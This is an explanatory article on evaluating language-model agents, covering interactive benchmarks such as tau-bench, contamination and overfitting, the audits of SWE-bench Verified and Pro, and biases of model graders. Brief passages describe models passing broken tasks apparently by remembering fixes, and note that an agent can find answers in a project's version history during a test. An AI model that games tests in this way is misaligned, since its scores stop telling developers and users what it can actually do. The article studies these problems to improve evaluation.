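# Dynamic and interactive evaluation of LLM agents compared with static benchmarks and model-based grading

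## What are static benchmarks, model graders and interactive evaluations?

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing computer systems. For large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, it has usually meant a list of questions and an agreed way to score the answers. Developers run each new model on the list and publish the share it gets right. A static benchmark is one whose tasks and scoring rules do not change after publication. A typical example is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects released in 2020.

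A short program can mark multiple-choice answers but not a summary or a piece of advice. People can mark those, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a second language model instead. This model grader, usually called an "LLM-as-a-judge", reads the answer, sometimes alongside a list of criteria, and returns a score or a preference.

Critics object to both fixed tests and model graders. Training data may contain a fixed test's questions, which is one form of contamination, and model graders have biases of their own. Many language models also now work as agents, taking actions through tools over many steps, such as searching a database, editing files or clicking through a website, and a list of questions does not test that. Critics propose two remedies. A dynamic benchmark replaces, generates or alters its tasks over time, which is meant to defeat contamination. An interactive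 evaluation puts the model in a setting that responds to what it does, which is meant to bring out behaviour that a written answer cannot show. A test can have either property without the other, though people often treat the two as the same.

### The parts of a test

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines terms that fit most tests. A task is a single test item with its inputs and success criterion. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and testers usually run several because a model's output varies from run to run.

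An evaluation may test a model alone, but an agent evaluation tests a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. The score depends on both, so two teams that test the same model in different scaffolds can get different results.

The environment is whatever the agent acts in, such as software, a website, a game or a simulated world. In OSWorld, a test of computer use with 369 tasks, the environment is a virtual machine, a complete desktop computer simulated in software. A configuration file sets up each task, for example by opening a document (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents*). The agent receives screenshots and a machine-readable description of the screen, and responds with mouse movements, clicks and key presses.

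The trajectory is the full record of observations, actions and results in one attempt. The outcome is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by telling the customer that the flight is booked. That message is part of the trajectory, but the outcome is whether the database now holds a reservation.

A grader turns some part of this into a verdict. If the grader is a program, it may compare an answer with a stored reference or inspect what the agent left behind, which is called a state check. According to Anthropic's comparison, programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they may fail valid solutions that take an unexpected form. Model graders can assess open-ended work, but they cost more, their verdicts vary between runs, and testers have to calibrate them against human judgment. Human experts set the standard but are too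 expensive for most large tests. The score summarizes the verdicts, most simply as the share of attempts that succeed.

### One customer-service task from start to finish

All of these parts are easy to see in *τ-bench* (read "tau-bench"), a test that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at Sierra, a company that deploys customer-service agents. The retail part simulates an online shop with a database of 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. The agent cannot open the database directly. It has 15 tools, seven of which change records, and a written policy on what it may do for customers. A second language model, a version of GPT-4 in the original release, plays the customer. It follows instructions that the agent cannot see, and it sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls.

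In the first retail task, the simulated user plays Yusuf Rossi, who wants to exchange two items from an order he has received. He wants a mechanical keyboard with clicky switches, and will give up the backlight if the shop has no full-size clicky model with RGB (multicoloured) lighting. He also wants a smart thermostat that works with Google Home, and he likes to have everything dealt with in one go. The task consists of the instruction containing these details and an annotation with the correct change to the database, which is a single exchange covering both items. The agent sees neither the instruction nor the annotation. In the attempt that Yao and colleagues print in full, the system under test is OpenAI's GPT-4o with the shop's tools and policy, and the environment consists of the database and the simulated user.

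The customer starts by asking about "a couple of exchanges". The agent requests his email address to confirm his identity. He would rather not give it and offers his name and zip code instead, which the policy allows. The agent finds his account and asks what he wants to exchange, and he begins with the keyboard. The agent fetches the order, whose status is "delivered", and then the list of keyboards. It tells him that no full-size clicky model with RGB lighting is available and offers two others. He picks the one without a backlight and confirms. The agent then calls the exchange tool for the keyboard alone.

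That call decides the outcome of the attempt because it changes the status of the whole order to "exchange requested", and the exchange tool accepts only delivered orders. When the customer moves on to the thermostat, the agent finds a suitable model, gets his consent and calls the tool again, but the tool returns an error. The agent then hands him over to a human colleague with a note that incorrectly lists the order's status as "delivered". The trajectory is everything from the opening message to the handover.

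The policy already covered this problem. The exchange tool works only once per order, so the agent must first collect every item and remind the customer to check that the list is complete. The customer is hard to blame for bringing up his items one at a time, because he had mentioned more than one exchange in his first message, and real customers do not know a shop's internal rules either.

An episode normally finishes when the simulated user sends a stop signal. The grader, a short program, then computes

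$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal database and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information that the task requires. In Rossi's case the goal database has two items exchanged and the real one has only the keyboard, so the attempt scores 0. The half that went well earns nothing.

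The second factor matters in another retail task, where the customer, Mei Davis, can either return a water bottle or exchange two other items. She wants the option that saves her more money and wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its only change to the database is to return the bottle, with the refund going to the right credit card, and if the strings "54.04" and "41.64" appear somewhere in its replies.

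This kind of grader does not check how the agent reached the result. The agent can phrase its questions as it likes and look up whatever it likes, so the test does not need a judge to assess the conversation. However, an agent can pass despite acting improperly along the way. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that returned the bottle without asking Davis for confirmation would break the policy and still score 1.

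Averaged over the retail tasks, the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 61.2% of attempts. Yao and colleagues also wanted to know how dependable it was, and introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. If an agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeed, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

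with the average running over tasks. For k = 8 the retail figure fell below 25%. That is poor for a shop assistant, but it is far above what the average alone would suggest. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, eight successes in a row would occur about 2% of the time. So the agent must have solved some tasks nearly always and others seldom, a pattern that the single percentage hides.

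Sierra has since revised the test. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous descriptions. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, corrects tasks in the older domains and adds a banking domain and voice tests. Success in the banking tasks also depends on making the right changes to the database, however polished the conversation sounds.

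### What makes an evaluation interactive

In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) treat evaluation as a procedure that maps evidence to judgments, $E: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$. Here $\mathcal{X}$ is everything the evaluator accepts as evidence, and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the range of possible judgments, such as a score, a ranking or a pass. In a multiple-choice test, the evidence is the chosen letter. They call an evaluation interactive when the evidence includes "trajectories generated by consequential interaction" and the procedure maps those trajectories to judgments about how the whole system performs.

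The key word is "consequential". The system has to act in a loop with something outside itself, whether tools, an environment, users or other agents. What it encounters next has to depend at least partly on what it did before, and this dependence has to matter for the evaluation. Rossi's order meets all of these conditions, since the first exchange changed the order, the changed order blocked the second exchange, and the missing exchange determined the score.

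Several things that look interactive fall outside the definition:

- A scripted dialogue does not count, however many turns it has, if the later prompts are the same whatever the model replies. MT-Bench, a well-known test of chat models, works this way: each task has two turns, and its makers wrote the second question in advance.
- Tool calls do not count if they are only hidden computation. A model that uses a calculator on the way to an answer is still answering a question.
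- Chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, does not count by itself, because nothing outside the model responds to it.

A short task can count as interactive if the result of one tool call changes what follows. A benchmark that introduces new questions every month and scores the final answers is dynamic but not interactive. Running code doesn't make an evaluation interactive either if the evaluator runs it only to check a finished submission.

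SWE-bench is harder to classify. Its tasks are real problems that users reported in open-source software projects, and the projects' own automated tests check whether a proposed fix works. In the original set-up, as Zhu and colleagues recount, the prompt included the relevant code and the model wrote its fix in one go. The best model of the time, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the problems. Later scaffolds gave models a terminal for searching and editing files, so the same tasks could test how a model acts instead of how it answers a single prompt.

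Xuan and colleagues classify SWE-bench among "task-driven extensions" of older benchmarks and τ-bench as interactive evaluation, although both mainly grade the end result. They also criticize many interactive tests for recording whole trajectories but scoring only the final outcome. If their definition required the grader to read the trajectory, τ-bench would barely qualify. The definition is easier to apply if it requires only that an agent's earlier actions change the conditions it faces later and, through them, its score. τ-bench is then interactive, and so is SWE-bench whenever the model works through a terminal.

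### Three separate choices

The designer of a test makes three independent choices: whether the tasks are fixed or new, whether the system answers or acts, and who or what decides whether it succeeded. The choices are independent, so SWE-bench switched from having systems answer to having them act without needing to change its tasks or grader. Other tests combine the choices differently. LiveCodeBench is a programming test that adds new problems over time, and WebArena gives agents errands on working copies of websites.

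| Test | Tasks | What the system does | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Fixed | Answers | Reference answers |
| MT-Bench | Fixed | Answers | Model grader |
| LiveCodeBench | New problems over time | Answers with code | Software tests |
| τ-bench | Fixed | Acts | State check, plus a search for required strings |
| WebArena | Fixed | Acts | State check for some tasks, model grader for others |

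The last row shows that a single benchmark can use more than one kind of grader. If a WebArena task changes something on a website, a program inspects the site afterwards. If the task asks for a piece of information, GPT-4 may judge whether the agent's answer means the same as the reference answer. Objections to model graders are therefore not objections to static benchmarks in general, and an interactive test may well have the same fixed task list and kind of grader as the tests it is meant to improve on.

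### How common each design is

*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) counts how often researchers make each choice. It covers 14,767 papers that introduced or substantially updated a benchmark and appeared on the preprint server arXiv between January 2022 and August 2026. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, read each paper and labelled its design, and a paper could receive several labels of one kind. Wang checked a random 100 papers by hand and found that 99 belonged in the collection. Nobody checked the design labels in a comparable way, so small differences between years mean little.

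The larger changes are more robust to labelling errors. Wang calculated that if 5% of the labels in each year were wrong in the least favourable direction, the rise in interactive designs would shrink to about 9 percentage points and the rise in model grading to between 4 and 5. The table compares the same eight months in both years.

| Share of benchmark papers | January to August 2024 | January to August 2026 |
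|---|---|---|
| Interactive design | 9.5% | 28.2% |
| Fixed collection of tasks or starting states | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| Both of these | 7.8% | 25.1% |
| Model grader, all papers | 25.8% | 40.3% |
| Model grader, agent tests only | 26.3% | 44.0% |
| Grading by execution or state of the environment | 16.9% | 28.4% |
| Grading by reference answer or metric | 72.6% | 59.6% |
| Human judges | 9.8% | 4.7% |

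The share of papers with interactive designs tripled, while the share with fixed collections barely fell. Of the 1,615 interactive papers in the 2026 months, 1,441 (about nine in ten) were also labeled as using a fixed collection. Because the labels apply to whole papers, some of these may describe two separate tests, one fixed and one interactive. Most probably describe tests like τ-bench, which has a fixed list of starting points but lets each attempt unfold differently. Tests that generate their scored items while they run stayed rare, at 6.7% in 2024 and 7.5% in 2026.

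Grading by execution and model grading both became more common. The rise in model grading was less expected, since a program can inspect the traces an agent leaves, and a shift towards agents might therefore have reduced the need for model graders. In the 2026 months, model grading was more common among agent tests than among other tests, 38.8% of which used it. Nearly all of the overall rise in model grading came from greater use within both agent and non-agent tests, and the growing number of agent tests accounts for only about half a percentage point.

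These are counts of proposals, so a benchmark that nobody ran after publication counts as much as one that every developer reports. They still show clearly enough what researchers build. Interactive evaluation has not replaced fixed tasks or model graders, and the complaints against both also apply to many of the tests that critics recommend instead.

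## Do fixed test sets overfit, and by how much?

A fixed benchmark can lose its value through three faults that critics often confuse. Contamination occurs when a model has been exposed to the test's tasks or their answers. Adaptive overfitting comes from repeatedly choosing models by their score on the same test, and can happen even if no model ever sees an answer. Defective tasks have misleading instructions or faulty grading, so good solutions fail or poor ones pass.

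Contamination and adaptive overfitting raise scores. Defective tasks mostly lower them, although lax grading raises them. Writing new tasks addresses contamination for a while, but the new tasks may be just as defective as the old ones, as the history of SWE-bench shows.

### Contamination

Xu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, distinguish four levels of contamination by what the training data contain. The mildest is material on the same topic or from the same source as the benchmark. The second is information about the benchmark, such as how often each answer is correct. The third is the questions without their answers, and the most severe is the questions with their answers. The milder levels are harder to detect. For example, a filter that looks for the exact text of a programming problem will miss a tutorial on how to solve it.

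A simple formula describes the effect on a score:

$$\text{observed score} = (1-c)\,a + c\,m$$

Exposure to test tasks inflates a model's score by $c(m-a)$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy without exposure, $c$ is the share of tasks it has seen, and $m$ is its accuracy on those tasks. If a model would solve 60% of tasks without exposure, has seen 20% of them, and solves 95% of the ones it has seen, its score is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.67, an inflation of 7 percentage points. It would therefore rank above a better model that solves 65% and has seen none of the tasks.

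The inflation depends on how much exposure can raise accuracy. With the same $c$ and $m$, a model that solves 90% unaided gains only 1 point. If $m$ equals $a$, exposure makes no difference. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes research on cases where training and test data overlap but performance does not improve. It also cites earlier work showing that a model may memorize test data without using it.

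A published score depends on the model's accuracy on unseen tasks ($a$), the share of tasks it has seen ($c$), and its accuracy on the seen tasks, and the score alone can't separate them. A score of 0.67 could come from a clean model with $a$ = 0.67, or from a model with $a$ = 0.60 that has seen half the tasks and solves 74% of those. An auditor who shows that a model remembers some tasks has therefore shown that $c$ is above zero, but not how much the score is inflated.

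One way to estimate the inflation is to compare scores on tasks that resemble the training data with scores on tasks that do not. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. Performance on the tasks most and least similar to the training data differed by 32% to 62.5%. This gap probably overstates the effect of exposure, since common types of problem may be easier as well as more frequent in training data.

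### Adaptive overfitting

Suppose a test has $n$ items, drawn at random from all the tasks it is meant to represent, and someone uses it to compare $k$ models that already existed when the test appeared. Luck will push each score a little above or below the model's true accuracy. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard bound on these errors:

$$\Pr\left[\text{at least one score is off by more than } \varepsilon\right] \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

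With 4,000 items, a single model's score lies within 2.1 percentage points of its true accuracy with at least 95% probability. For 1,000 models at once, the margin is only 3.6 points, because it grows with $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, where $k$ is the number of models and $n$ the number of items.

The bound assumes that nobody used the test to design the models. Once a developer builds a new model in response to earlier scores on the test, that model depends on the test items, and the bound no longer applies.

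Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows how large the error can become. The test consists of yes-or-no items with hidden answers, and the entrant knows nothing about the subject. The entrant submits 1,000 random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and fills in a final sheet by majority vote among them on each item. The kept sheets agree with the hidden answers slightly more than half the time, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, the final sheet would score about 61% on a test of 4,000 items, but it would score 50% on new items. The error grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ is the number of items, so quadrupling the submissions roughly doubles it.

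Their remedy, the Ladder, limits what an entrant can learn from each submission. The organizer sets a margin, say one percentage point, and tracks the entrant's best error rate so far. If a new submission beats that rate by more than the margin, the organizer announces the new rate, rounded to the nearest point. Otherwise the organizer repeats the old one. If an entrant's best rate is 30%, submitting a model with 29.5% errors leaves the announced rate at 30%, while submitting one with 28.7% errors lowers it to 29%.

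Since every announced improvement must be worth about a point, there can be only about a hundred of them. Between improvements the entrant learns almost nothing. This keeps the number of possible histories small enough to list, in principle, every model that the entrant might submit, and the standard bound then applies to the whole list. Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable margin the error of the announced best score is, with high probability, at most of order

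$$\left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

whatever strategy the entrant follows. The number of submissions now matters only through its logarithm. No method can get the error below order $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, so the Ladder gives up some precision in exchange for this protection. It also assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) contains a bound in which the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts.

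The attack is a worst case, and real competitors may overfit far less. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary scoring. They suggest this is because people who use a test only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are already more or less following the Ladder.

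Public language-model benchmarks usually have nobody to run a Ladder. Developers can download the tasks and privately test as many versions of a model as they like, so outsiders don't know $k$. How much adaptive overfitting this causes is an empirical question.

### Rebuilding the test

The most direct way to measure either kind of overfitting is to rebuild the test with new items and run the same models on both versions. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for almost a decade. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

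That looks like severe overfitting, but Recht and colleagues concluded that it mostly was not. They split the difference between the error rates on the old test $S$ and the new test $S'$ into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})$$

$\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ are the populations of images that the two tests come from. The term $L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the adaptivity gap, which arises when researchers tune their models to the old test. The term $L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}$ is the difference in difficulty between the populations, and $L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'}$ is due to chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance accounts for about one point at most.

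To tell whether scores fell because models had been tuned to the old test or because the new images were harder, they compared older and newer models. Later models are the product of more tuning on the old test, so if tuning had inflated their scores, their lead over earlier models should shrink on new images. Instead, the best model's lead over AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, grew from 26.4 points on the old ImageNet test to 28.2 on the new one. AlexNet's score fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Across all the models, each additional point on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new test for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the rankings hardly changed.

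The more likely cause was an unintended difference in difficulty. To choose images, Recht and colleagues asked several paid workers whether each photograph showed a given object. They then built three versions of the new test from the same pool. All three were correctly labelled, but they differed in how many workers had to agree on an image. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test for the version closest to the original procedure, 3.2 points lower for a stricter version, and 2.1 points higher for the version with the most recognizable images.

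Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had inflated all the scores by about the same amount. Even so, their experiment is good evidence that years of competition on one test can produce real progress. It also means a lower score on a new test isn't evidence of overfitting until someone has shown that the new test is no harder.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took much more trouble over this. GSM8k is a popular set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. At the data company Scale AI, they had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, and then checked the result in several ways:

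- Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- People working for 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, which suggests that the new set was if anything slightly easier.
- Two language models released before GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. With 1,205 problems, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 2 points, so consistent drops across a model family are stronger evidence of overfitting than a small drop in one model.

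Contamination probably caused at least part of the drops, since models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old test tended to drop more on the new one (Spearman's $r^2$ = 0.36). Adaptive overfitting may also have contributed, since several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on the new problems.

A model could overfit and still be able to reason. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the leading models had also seen GSM8k but were good enough to solve such problems without having seen them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. For the leading models, $c$ in the mixture formula may have been well above zero while $m - a$ was close to zero.

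Both studies are now dated. The image classifiers learned from fixed collections of photographs, not from a large part of the public internet, and Zhang and colleagues ran their commercial models between April and July 2024. Grade-school arithmetic was already nearly too easy for the best models, so there was little room for their scores to be inflated. A harder test with public answers is more vulnerable to inflated scores, and SWE-bench became the best-known case.

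### The two audits of SWE-bench

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws on 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes with the developers' own change, known as the reference fix, and two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, while the second checks that the fix has not broken anything else. The model receives the problem description and the code, but not the tests.

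OpenAI found early on that some of SWE-bench's tests rejected correct solutions. It had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it released 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported their scores on it with each model launch. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the test.

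OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on February 23, describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's older models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation that the description did not mention. One task asked for a diagram tool to recognize type hints in Python code. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used any other name failed.
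- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One reference fix had solved three separate problems in a mathematics library, but the task described only one of them, and models that fixed it correctly failed the tests for the other two.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If those tasks were impossible and all the rest were sound, a model could legitimately score at most 83.6%. Morph, a software vendor, put the range for leading models at 80 to 95% in September 2026, so some had apparently passed tasks they had little chance of solving from the description alone.

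OpenAI had already noticed something similar in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, which it had apparently learned from public release notes.

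The company then looked for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, reference fix and tests for each task, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models recalled parts of some tasks or their fixes:

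- GPT-5.2 reproduced one exact fix after a short hint.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the changed code word for word.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a description and its fix, with little more than the task's identification number to go on.

These examples show that leading models from three companies had seen at least some of the answers, but not how many, because OpenAI published selected cases without a rate for each model. Persistent questioning can also draw out memories that a model would not use in an ordinary attempt. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but does not estimate how much this raised their scores.

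Contamination and defective tasks reinforce each other. A strong model may gain little from having seen the answer to a sound task. But when the tests require a function name that the task description doesn't mention, the model's unaided accuracy $a$ is close to zero, and remembering the name can turn a failure into a pass. As models come to solve nearly all the sound tasks, the defective ones account for more of the remaining differences between models.

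OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer Scale AI test with longer tasks. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but less often than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Scores on SWE-bench Pro were already rising fast. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 57.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 64.3% and Claude Mythos Preview 77.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

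In July 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro as well, and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code before a researcher made the final judgment, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five engineers examined each task and identified 249 (34.1%). The true number may be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and retracted the recommendation to adopt SWE-bench Pro that it had made five months earlier.

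Interactive evaluation does not by itself prevent contamination. Agents now take both versions of SWE-bench interactively, but this protected neither version because the tasks were still a fixed public list with public solutions. Grading by software tests also does not guarantee that those tests check the right thing.

### How a score can exceed the share of sound tasks

At 80.3%, a model passes more tasks than OpenAI's reviewers considered sound. The size of the excess depends on whose count one uses.

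| Share of the 731 public tasks | Agent review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Not found broken | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Excess of the 80.3% score | 7.7 points | 14.4 points |
| Broken mainly because the tests check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Excess left if the model passed all of those | 3.6 points | 5.0 points |

A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. Even if the model solved every sound task, it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. The real number is probably higher, since the model is unlikely to have solved every sound task.

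Tests that check too little can explain some of these passes, because they let incomplete fixes through. New tests written for older SWE-bench tasks have exposed wrong passes of this kind. But too few tasks have this problem to account for the whole excess. Under either count, the model must have passed a few dozen tasks with over-strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions.

Memory of the original fixes is an obvious possible explanation, but a task labeled "broken" can still be solvable. An over-strict test rejects many correct solutions, but a model that follows the project's naming habits may still produce the expected one. Some labels are probably also wrong, since the two reviews' totals differed by 49 tasks. An agent can also find a solution in its environment during the test, for instance in the project's version history.

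The excess shows that 80.3% can't be read as the share of problems the model properly solved. It doesn't measure contamination or, by itself, prove that there was any. Comparing pass rates on over-strict tasks whose fixes are public with those on similar tasks whose fixes have stayed private would reveal more. Outsiders would need to know which tasks are broken to do this, but as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its conclusions on both benchmarks without labels for individual tasks.

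Broken tasks alone cannot explain the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% either. Even if the later model passed every task that the engineers considered broken, it must also have passed sound tasks amounting to 46.2% of the test, about twice the earlier model's score on the whole test. Memorization may have helped with sound tasks too, so this comparison isn't a clean measure of progress.

Some defects are much easier to find because the reference solution itself fails the tests. ProgramBench asks agents to rebuild 200 existing programs so that they behave like the originals. When Anthropic used ProgramBench in 2026, it left out 34 tasks because the original program scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests. The same check would not have caught the over-strict tests in SWE-bench, because the reference fix passes them by design.

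### Evidence from the models of 2026

The ideal evidence on current models would come from a new test matched to an old one in difficulty, as GSM1k was. The figures that developers and vendors published in 2026 are less direct evidence, and they support different conclusions.

Anthropic tried to remove the effect of memorization from its SWE-bench scores. *Benchmark Contamination*, part of an outside summary of the company's system card (its technical report) for Claude Mythos Preview, explains the method. A Claude model compares each proposed fix with the reference fix and estimates the probability that the tested model was working from memory. Identical code and distinctive comments raise the estimate, while similarities that any competent programmer would produce do not. Anthropic can discard tasks above a chosen threshold and compare the models on the rest. According to *Section 6* of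 the same summary, the new model's gains remained at every threshold. Anthropic could not resolve its concerns about contamination in MMMU-Pro, a test with images, and left that result out.

This is decent evidence that memorized fixes were not the main reason for the improvement over earlier models. It is weaker evidence of how much memorization inflated the scores, because a filter of this kind catches copied code but may well miss a model that remembers only which function to change or what to call a parameter, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`. Anthropic also used its own model to check its own product.

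Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 has a similar footnote. In it, as quoted in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, Anthropic wrote that the improvement over Opus 4.6 remained after it excluded problems with signs of memorization. But Anthropic published only the unfiltered score of 64.3% and didn't list the excluded problems, so readers can't use the check to compare Opus 4.7 with another company's model. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 in the same month also had a footnote about evidence of memorization on SWE-bench Pro.

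Another approach is to check whether a model does unusually well on the suspect test. *How good is Mythos?* compares Claude Mythos Preview with the trend in earlier models' scores. The model was a month or two ahead of that trend on many high-quality benchmarks and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro. Memorization could account for the extra lead, but so could a particular strength in programming, and the estimate is uncertain.

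Tests with new problems show that the best models do not need leaked answers to score highly. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place in March, after Anthropic had collected almost all the training data for Claude Mythos 5. The model scored 99.8% at most settings, with a panel of three models grading the proofs. It scored 78.5% on 71 questions drawn from mathematics papers of March and April 2026. But neither result measures overfitting on an older test, because there is no score on matched older problems for comparison.

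Private programming tests come closer to the SWE-bench problem. SWE-bench Pro includes a set of tasks, drawn from commercial software, that Scale AI has not published. Morph reports that in September 2026 Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led on both sets, with 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private ones. Contamination could explain the 10-point gap, but the commercial software could also be harder to work with. The ImageNet experiment showed that an unplanned difference in difficulty can produce an even larger gap.

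The same objection applies with more force to Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), which tests systems on code licensed from private businesses. The best system, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, solved 38.8%. The test has only ten tasks, and nobody matched them to SWE-bench. The low score may reflect the difficulty of company code, but it doesn't measure how far public scores are inflated.

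Keeping tasks private also makes their defects harder for outsiders to find. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal programming test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without disclosing what the test contained or how anyone had checked it. Ganhotra argues that every published score, public or internal, should come with an audit trail. The audit trail would include the results of manual reviews, any requirements that the tests assume but the tasks do not state, the checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the cleaner part of the test. These disclosures would let readers see how much of a model's lead remains without the suspect tasks, though they would not remove contamination.

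## How biased are model graders?

Model graders score open-ended work that a program cannot check, and about 40% of new benchmark papers now use one. Unlike a faulty software test, which gives the same code the same verdict every time, a model grader may change its verdict when the order of two answers is reversed. It may also grade one system more leniently than another.

### What the grader sees

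A model grader's prompt usually takes one of three forms:

- In a pairwise choice, the grader sees a question and two answers, and says which is better or declares a tie.
- For a single score, it sees one answer and a scale. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, used a scale from 0 to 5 that describes anything below 1 as unacceptable and 5 as excellent, with a pass mark of 4. The grader returns the score, a decision to accept or reject, and its reasons.
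- With a rubric, it scores each criterion separately. The graders that Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested in *AgentJudgeBench* assessed plans for using software tools. They gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for the choice of tools, the inputs, the order of the steps and the coverage of the request.

Any of these prompts can also include a reference answer, but this does not always help. Verma and colleagues used 3,808 synthetic office tasks, each with a known correct sequence of tool calls. Five language models wrote plans for the tasks, and a program scored each plan against the correct sequence. Six model graders then scored the plans with and without that sequence as a reference. The reference brought some graders closer to the program's scores, but it moved GPT-5.4 further away by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9 points.

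Verma and colleagues think these two graders treated the reference's order of steps as the only acceptable one and marked down plans that would have worked equally well. One of their experiments complicates this explanation. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the reference for an unrelated task, its scores matched the program's about as well as before, though a grader that followed the reference closely should have done much worse.

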